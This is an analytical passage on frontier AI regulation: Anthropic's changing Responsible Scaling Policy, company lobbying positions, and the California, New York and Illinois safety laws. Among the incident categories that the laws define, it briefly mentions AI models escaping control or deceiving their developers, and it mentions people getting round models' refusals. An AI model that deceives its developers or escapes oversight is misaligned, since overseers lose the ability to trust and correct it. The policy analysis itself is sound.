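Under the transparency requirement, each company would have to adopt and publish a policy like the RSP, with a general description of its capability thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers. It would also have to publish risk evaluations for each new generation of models. Anthropic also called for "some mechanism" to verify that these statements were accurate. It pointed out that the public and lawmakers could not verify whether any company followed its policy or what its tests had found. The five senators who questioned OpenAI that summer had faced the same problem.

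The post did not describe the mechanism. A clerk with access to the records could discover that Anthropic had finished its tests three days late. Someone would need the model, considerable skill and time to repeat the work to discover that testers had not tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. A law that required only a check of the records could satisfy Anthropic's wording and miss the faults most likely to matter.

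Anthropic wanted incentives as well, because of the danger Amodei had raised with Newsom in August, that a company might publish a very weak policy. It suggested several ways of discouraging this:

- Regulators could name the dangers that a policy must address, under some standard of reasonableness, and leave the details to the company.
- They could specify the standards that a policy must meet.
- The government could question companies about their policies, compare the answers, and hold to account any company whose policy was obviously worse than the best practice.
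- Lawmakers could encourage safe practices indirectly. The post gave no example, but in its SB 1047 letters Anthropic had favoured liability for developers whose weak precautions contributed to a catastrophe.

These options would produce very different laws. Suppose a developer's policy requires tests for help with biological weapons, but only with the model's refusals switched on. If regulators only name the dangers, the policy already covers biology, so an official would have to argue that the test was unreasonable. If a standard specifically required tests without refusals, officials would catch the fault at once, but the standard would need revision as methods changed. If officials compare policies, they will notice the gap only if other developers test more thoroughly.

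Anthropic did not commit to a particular mechanism because it was uncertain which was best. It insisted only that the mechanism be flexible, so that regulation could incorporate better practices as companies developed them. It also wanted a proposal that "a critical mass of stakeholders" could support, and it thought SB 1047 had lacked that support.

The options in Anthropic's post ranged from binding standards to little more than a questionnaire. That range was a reasonable way to build a coalition, but it let a company endorse the whole post and then oppose any enforceable version. Anthropic also did not mention whether a regulator should be able to stop a release, a power Amodei had asked the Senate for in July 2023.

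Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible" and easy to understand, because complexity makes the effects of a law harder to predict. It also feared that if people came to associate preventing catastrophes with burdensome or illogical rules, they would turn against both.

### What Anthropic wanted the law to leave out

Anthropic ended the post with answers to questions from people who were sceptical of any AI regulation or preferred a different kind.

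Some people wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than models, as IBM and Google had proposed in 2023. Anthropic replied that companies sell products such as ChatGPT and Claude for general purposes. The same product writes code, summarises documents and could in principle help with a catastrophic attack, so a regulator cannot list its uses in advance. Anthropic conceded that regulating by use might make more sense when another business builds a product on a model, but noted that many of those products also let users ask the model for almost anything. It added that training a leading model takes chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes the underlying model the easiest thing to track.

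When asked about deepfakes and child safety, Anthropic said the post dealt only with risks that came from the most computationally demanding models and that existing law addressed poorly. For campaigners worried about those more immediate harms, the reply amounted to a list of Anthropic's voluntary projects.

Anthropic wanted the law neither to favour nor to penalise developers for publishing their models' weights, but to base rules on measured risk. If open weights carried a special danger, for instance because anybody could retrain the model on harmful material, Anthropic wanted the law to encourage developers to deal with it, as with any other danger.

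A law based on the RSP would still favour closed developers, much as OpenAI's proposed test for releasing weights did. In a footnote to the October 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that it might be "difficult or impossible" for a model with published weights to pass the ASL-3 red-teaming tests.

Others feared that regulation would slow innovation and help America's adversaries. Anthropic accepted that regulation would impose some burden, but aimed to keep it "small and manageable" while greatly reducing risk. It argued that under an RSP-like rule, quick tests would clear models that could not cause a catastrophe, and only the rest would face delay. It also argued that better security would make it harder for rivals and foreign spies to steal American technology, and said its safety research had sometimes produced unexpected benefits for AI science.

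Anthropic's case for regulation included no estimate of the cost. The only indication is in its October policy, where the company expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. A well-funded laboratory can afford that, though many people would hesitate to call the cost small.

Anthropic preferred federal to state law because a federal statute would be uniform, could draw on the government's knowledge of bioterrorism and cybersecurity, and would strengthen America's position in talks with other countries. But it doubted that Congress would act in time, so it wanted to pursue state law alongside federal law, as a backstop that a later federal statute might displace. OpenAI had cited much the same preference for federal law that August in opposing SB 1047. Anthropic also suggested that governments recognise one another's standards, so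 that a company would not have to satisfy each country's regulator separately.

### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic kept revising the RSP after the post. In March 2025, it dropped its promise to define the next safety level before it reached the current one, because it no longer thought that dangerous capabilities fell neatly into levels. In May 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic explained that weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people getting round a model's refusals, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to it. This is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it began operating under ASL-3 and had to meet it.

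The largest change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of the RSP. In 2024, Anthropic had described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. A separate list gives recommendations for what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

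Anthropic's main reason for supporting regulation was a collective-action problem. Each developer would accept a restriction that applied to all of them but would be worse off accepting it alone. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If it paused and less careful companies did not, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

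Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, and by the time such studies finished, stronger models were available.
- The political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic had hoped to use a crossed threshold as evidence to persuade governments to act, and its own uncertainty made that evidence weak.
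- The highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which judged that nobody could currently protect model weights against the most capable states, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

Anthropic rejected keeping the old structure and defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, because it considered this against the spirit of the policy.

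Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good.

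Suppose Anthropic trains a model like this and expects a rival with weak safeguards to have one a few months later. This is the kind of race that most worries people, but neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and the rival has no strong safeguards. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing, but it has not committed to doing so. If it goes ahead mainly because its rivals are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report explaining the decision.

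### Whether version 3.0 contradicts the post of October 2024

Anthropic's 2024 claim that companies could comply and remain competitive has held up in part. By its own account, Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, and it still maintains them. That is more evidence than it had when it published the post. But it now believes that a company that met the more demanding levels alone might fall behind or fail.

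The old promise was also less firm than it looked. In a footnote to the October 2024 policy, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The first RSP had contained only a narrow exception for extreme emergencies. In its post, Anthropic told governments that its policy was compatible with competition, but did not mention that the policy already let it lower its safeguards if competition made them too hard to maintain.

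In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 also changed the starting point for future safeguards. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They still thought the promise to pause was useful, because breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny and keeping it would have credibly signalled danger.

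Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, expected it to upset some people. Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP, but conceded that readers could easily have taken the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". In the post's LessWrong discussion, one commenter cited an earlier description of such commitments, under which companies would delay a model if necessary to get safeguards ready, and thought it would be odd to read that description as including an unstated "unless other groups are not also delaying".

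In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders who followed the subject closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises from AI labs worthless. He asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic could not.

Williams and Freund offer a reasonable defence of the change. They point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could mean a costly pause. If Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on the exception, it would have been tempted to argue that its contribution to the danger was small. They preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow, and they welcomed the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess its models' overall risk every three to six months and explain why it is going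 ahead. Their view of the update improved as they studied it, but they objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for one.

For a legislator, the episode strengthens the argument for binding rules. If a careful company cannot adopt the strictest safeguards while others do without them, the remedy is a law that applies to all of them. Williams and Freund drew this conclusion and thought Anthropic was lobbying for less than its own reasoning supported. Four months later, the company asked for considerably more.

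### From transparency in 2025 to the power to block releases in 2026

Anthropic's first detailed proposal after the post was comparatively modest. On 7 July 2025, it asked for a law requiring the largest developers to publish a "Secure Development Framework" explaining how they assess and reduce major risks. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* gives the suggested cutoffs as roughly $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

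Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* compared this framework to the company's own RSP and to the policies of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The company argued that a legal duty to publish would prevent developers from withdrawing disclosures as models became more powerful, and would give policymakers evidence on whether they needed to do more. Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) quoted Anthropic's warning that "rigid government-imposed standards" would be especially counterproductive because evaluation methods became outdated within months.

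In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that transparency alone could not guarantee a good policy, and its post asked for incentives too. Its emphasis later shifted toward transparency. In his 2026 essay, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the company "ultimately" settled on transparency as the right approach for the time, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. That account fits Anthropic's 2025 lobbying better than it fits the post. He also gives a more practical reason, that transparency measures had "felt like all that was possible".

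State law served as the backstop Anthropic had envisioned. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic said it had long wanted a federal framework but endorsed California's SB 53 because it believed developers should be open about how they manage catastrophic risks.

In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, dated 10 June 2026, Amodei wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify as safe, and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high standards. On a page of the same title, Anthropic also called transparency "no longer sufficient". Its detailed proposal, the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), specified much of what the 2024 post had left vague.

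| | October 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Not specified | Those that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| What they publish | A safety policy, and risk evaluations for each generation of models | A safety framework, system cards, and a risk report at least every six months |
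| Who checks | "Some mechanism" | An independent evaluator with access to the best models and the unredacted reports, who publishes a review |
| What happens if safeguards are too weak | Several possible incentives | Options including fines, a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use |
| Federal and state law | Federal law preferred; it could displace state law | Congress should displace state law only with a federal regime at least as strict as the framework's strongest measures |

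The framework covers biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse. Developers would have six months after the law passed to engage an evaluator. Because companies might look for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases. Evaluators would not be allowed a financial interest in the developer, and a common industry fund might pay them.

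An agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Anthropic was less sure how much power to give the agency. It suggested possible limits, such as requiring the agency to seek its remedies in court and barring it from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. That last limit would protect developers from political favouritism, but if a qualified evaluator with enough time wrongly cleared a dangerous model, the agency would have no grounds to intervene, even if its own scientists disagreed.

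The proposed law could bind Anthropic more tightly than its own policy does. Under the current RSP, version 3.4 of July 2026, Anthropic can release a model it considers a significant risk in absolute terms, as long as it explains why the benefits justify the release. Under the framework's agency option, the same finding in the company's own risk report would be grounds for a ban. This is consistent with Anthropic's argument about collective action, since the law would stop its rivals too. The law would also give every developer a reason to describe its risks mildly, much like the incentive Williams and Freund saw in the old thresholds. The independent evaluator would be the main protection against that.

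The proposal differs greatly from the SB 1047 letters, in which Anthropic opposed most enforcement before harm had occurred. But Anthropic had also written in August 2024 that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, and it made this proposal a little under two years later.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's ideas for regulating AI and cushioning its economic effects went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. A commentary published by Fudan University in Shanghai argued that safety and commercial interest can reinforce each other, because Amodei's warnings show investors that Anthropic is competent at managing risk before a possible stock market listing.

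The suspicion about dominance has some basis, because Anthropic already publishes risk reports similar to those it wants the law to require, so a new rule would cost it less than a competitor starting from nothing. But the size thresholds weaken the charge, because a start-up with modest revenue and research spending would have no duties under the framework, and the companies large enough to be covered can afford an evaluator. Anthropic also proposed that compliance should give a developer no immunity from lawsuits under state law, whereas a company mainly interested in protecting itself would probably have asked for that immunity.

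## What the companies asked law to require, compared with the laws passed

By December 2026, three American states, California, New York and Illinois, had passed safety laws for frontier developers. All three require the largest companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, which is close to what Anthropic asked for in 2024. None adopted the licence that OpenAI proposed in May 2023 or the pass mark that Amodei requested that July. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit.

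In the table, "silent" means a company took no position in its main testimony, filings and letters from 2023 and 2024, though it may have taken one elsewhere. The last column includes positions taken by Google, Google DeepMind's parent company.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence or registration | Registration of large training runs (June 2023); silent on licences | Licensing or registration (May 2023), then both (June 2023); silent from December 2023 | Silent on both, but against "upstream rules" from a single AI regulator (June 2023) |
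| Tests that must be passed | Yes, before release, by 2025 or 2026 (July 2023); silent (October 2024) | Yes, in spoken testimony (May 2023); no pass mark in writing (June 2023) | Silent on a general pass mark; wanted agreed limits on releasing weights (March 2024) |
| A published framework | Yes (July to October 2024) | Silent (2023–24) | Silent (2023–24) |
| Outside verification | Outside red teaming, once good testers existed (June 2023); third-party and government tests (July 2023); "some mechanism" (October 2024) | Independent audits, in spoken testimony (May 2023); left open (June 2023); independent red teaming, without saying whether by law (December 2023) | Audits useful but difficult (June 2023); praised outside testing, without asking for a legal duty (November 2023) |
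| Penalties before harm | No release after a failed test (July 2023); only for specified breaches or an imminent catastrophe (July 2024); several options (October 2024) | Loss of licence, in spoken testimony (May 2023); opposed SB 1047 as a whole (August 2024) | Existing regulators' powers (June 2023); opposed SB 1047 as a whole (June 2024) |
| A new agency | Open to one (July 2023); against the one in SB 1047 (July 2024) | Yes, in spoken testimony (May 2023); silent in writing (June 2023) | Against (June 2023) |
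| Federal or state law | Federal preferred, with state law as a backstop (October 2024) | Federal (August 2024) | Silent on the choice; opposed SB 1047 (June 2024) |

A legislator who quoted only the 2023 entries would have overstated what OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for a year later.

### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The main duties fall on "large frontier developers". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines these as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must do the following:

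- Write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, their capability thresholds, their safeguards, their protection of model weights and their use of outside testers.
- Publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, by the time they release a new model. A system card can contain these.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.
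- Report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to publish, report or follow its framework, or makes a materially false statement about it. The law also protects employees responsible for these risks who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. This closes part of the gap that Toner and Saunders had described to the Senate.

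SB 53 treats an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping control. This bar is much lower than the thousands of deaths in Anthropic's first RSP, but each company still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it set no particular standards for what companies disclose.

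New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but wrote that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had agreed with legislators on amendments that aligned it with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

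The rewrite cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Some duties remain stricter than California's. For example, developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident under the text published by the New York State Senate (2026). A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme. It can write rules and may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks.

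Illinois passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. The act follows the same template as the California and New York laws, and its maximum fines are the same as New York's. Companies must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

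The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must also hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI With New Safety Measures Act* found no equivalent requirement in California or New York. Wilson Sonsini indicates that the duty to have a framework also starts in 2028, so the law may produce little in its first year besides incident reports and some disclosures.

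### What became of each request

No state requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. New York comes closest to requiring registration. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model there unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs.

The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, although this wording makes it sound like a licence. The office can ask for more information, but the Act gives it no grounds for rejecting a complete statement. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Illinois also requires disclosure statements. Anthropic's 2023 proposal would have given officials much more information, because it called for a separate entry for each large training run.

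National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* cites reports from May 2026 that the Trump administration was weighing a rule requiring government clearance before certain frontier models could be released. That would be closer to the licence OpenAI proposed, but Congress had not enacted such a rule by December.

Amodei had also wanted mandatory tests with a pass mark by 2025 or 2026. By then, California required companies to describe their tests and publish the results, but it set no pass mark. Each company's own framework determines the consequences of a bad result.

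The laws match the companies' requests most closely in requiring developers to publish a safety framework. In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. New York's legislature made almost the same finding. OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore contributed to this part of the law by publishing frameworks, although neither had asked for a legal duty to do so. In its 2025 letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many others already followed.

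Companies can still rewrite their frameworks under SB 53, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This addresses undisclosed revisions, but a company can still weaken its framework because no one has to accept the justification.

SB 53 leaves existing liability law unchanged and omits the special rule for catastrophes that Anthropic had favoured in its SB 1047 letters. The RAISE Act expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else caused the harm. On liability, both laws require less of companies than Anthropic had favoured.

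An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns. California and New York now require companies only to explain how they use outside assessors and how much the assessors were involved with each model. A company could presumably comply by reporting that it had used none.

Illinois's audits go further and are a specific form of the "some mechanism" Anthropic asked for. They are still weaker than the audits Altman described to Senator Kennedy, because an Illinois auditor checks the company's compliance rather than the model.

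All three states can fine a company before anyone is hurt, on nearly the same grounds that Anthropic proposed in July 2024. Anthropic would also have let the state act against an imminent catastrophe. SB 53 instead requires the company to warn the authorities of one within 24 hours.

The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum, which legislators cut from $10 million to $1 million, is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company it can apply to. Trade associations still objected that $1 million was excessive for a possible paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. A shorter correction period might be reasonable for a missing document, but it makes little sense when a company has already released a model in breach of its own rules.

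On who should oversee AI, the states came closer to Google's position than to Altman's. California and Illinois assigned oversight to emergency management bodies and their attorneys general, and New York put its new office inside an existing department. But these officials have new powers over general-purpose models, whatever industry uses them, whereas Google had wanted regulators to apply their existing powers to AI in their own industries.

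The European Union gives officials stronger powers than any of the three states does. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission, test the models, including by red teaming, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that regulators can also consider other measures, such as the number of users. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order it to restrict,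 withdraw or recall a model.

### Federal preemption in December 2026

Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. As of early December 2026, no federal statute had displaced the three state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported on 29 November that the main attempts at preemption had been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement.

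The executive order President Trump signed in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

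The White House's policy framework, published in March 2026, asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The second restriction would conflict with the liability rule Anthropic defended in SB 1047.

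The Senate rejected a broad proposal to preempt state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In exchange, large developers would have to publish frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. These federal rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

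Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than the White House's proposals. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. In November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would stay in force. If Congress combined such a minimum with the six-monthly audits in the June draft, the federal requirement would presumably replace Illinois's annual audits. Illinois's 72-hour reporting rule could stay in force if the federal deadline were longer.

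Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found their plans for AI still unclear. At a panel on 1 December, the Republican Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised a three-year limit on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Unless Congress or a court intervenes, SB 53 will remain in force and the New York and Illinois laws will start in January.

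### A failed biological test under four sets of rules

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^27 operations, ten times as many as it used for the previous model. A month before the planned release, staff remove the model's refusals and find that it gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen. This crosses a threshold in the company's framework, which forbids release until stronger safeguards are in place. The safeguards won't be ready by the planned release date.

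Under OpenAI's written proposal of June 2023, the company would have had to register the training run, so the government would already know about the model. The company would also have needed a licence to create the model, since ten times the computing power would probably make it more capable than any model already shown to be safe. Before deployment, the company would have to assess the risks and adopt state-of-the-art safeguards. OpenAI did not write that a failed test must stop the release, though a licensing agency could presumably make this a condition. Altman's spoken version more clearly required the model to pass its tests before deployment, and it allowed the agency to withdraw the licence.

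Testing under Amodei's July 2023 proposal would probably have revealed the problem earlier, at a checkpoint during training. If the model failed the official biology test, the company could not release it. But the official test might not be the company's own, and Amodei did not settle whether testers would leave the safeguards on. If they did, a model that reliably refused dangerous requests might pass even though it had just failed the company's test. He also left open who would enforce the result.

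The rule Anthropic proposed in October 2024 would require the company to publish its framework and a risk evaluation of the new model, and would provide some way to check both. Whether the release had to stop would depend on which incentive legislators chose. If they set binding standards for frameworks, they could require a delay. If officials only compared companies' policies, the company might just have to explain itself. The more specific scheme in Anthropic's July 2024 letter would let the state act if the company released the model in breach of its framework.

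Under SB 53, the company must follow its framework, so it must delay the release. It does not have to report the failed test as a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer. If staff already use the model internally, the Office of Emergency Services should receive a summary of any assessment of the risks from that use, but if summaries are sent quarterly, this one could arrive after the planned release date. An employee responsible for these risks could warn the attorney general sooner.

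If the company releases the model anyway, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.005% of the company's annual revenue. If the new model would raise that revenue by 5%, or $1 billion a year, a month's delay would cost about $83 million, far more than the fine for a single violation. The fine alone would not deter the company, but bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits might.

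The company could also amend its framework to permit the release. It would then have up to 30 days to publish the change and its justification, and the model could already be on sale by then. At release, the company would have to publish a summary of its assessment and the results, though it could redact details for public safety. SB 53 itself gives no official the power to block the model.

### What would show that a request caused a law

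Of the three companies, the evidence of influence on SB 53 is strongest for Anthropic. The bill contains all the main requests in Anthropic's July 2024 letter, including a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. Senator Wiener, who had liked most of the letter's suggestions, introduced the bill less than six months after the letter.

Some of the resemblance has other explanations. SB 1047 already required written safety protocols before Anthropic sent its letter, so the idea cannot have come from the letter, although it might have come from the RSP. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 53 sought to implement the recommendations of Newsom's expert working group. In an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the committee credited the group's report with amendments requiring developers to disclose their capability thresholds. Anthropic's support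 for the bill in 2025 shows that it approved of the result, but doesn't show that it caused it.

The 15-day deadline would be a good place to look for influence, because a drafter who had not seen Anthropic's letter could easily have chosen another number. Dated drafts might show when the deadline entered the bill. Emails or meeting notes from Wiener's office might show who suggested it, and the drafters could say why they accepted it. A researcher would also have to check whether the working group or another company had proposed the same period, or an existing law already used it. If the early drafts said 72 hours and the number changed after a meeting with Anthropic, the case for influence would be strong. New York and Illinois chose 72 hours, so any influence on the deadline did not extend to their laws.

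Other clauses have too many possible sources to credit to one company. SB 53, for example, excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form outside AI models. This resembles the marginal-risk test that OpenAI, Google and academic researchers all supported in 2024 and that California's working group later recommended.

The committee recorded that legislators dropped the audits and cut the maximum fine to address opponents' concerns, but it did not say which opponents had secured which change. To attribute either change to OpenAI or Google, a researcher would need to know what each company told legislators in private and what it asked trade associations to say on its behalf.
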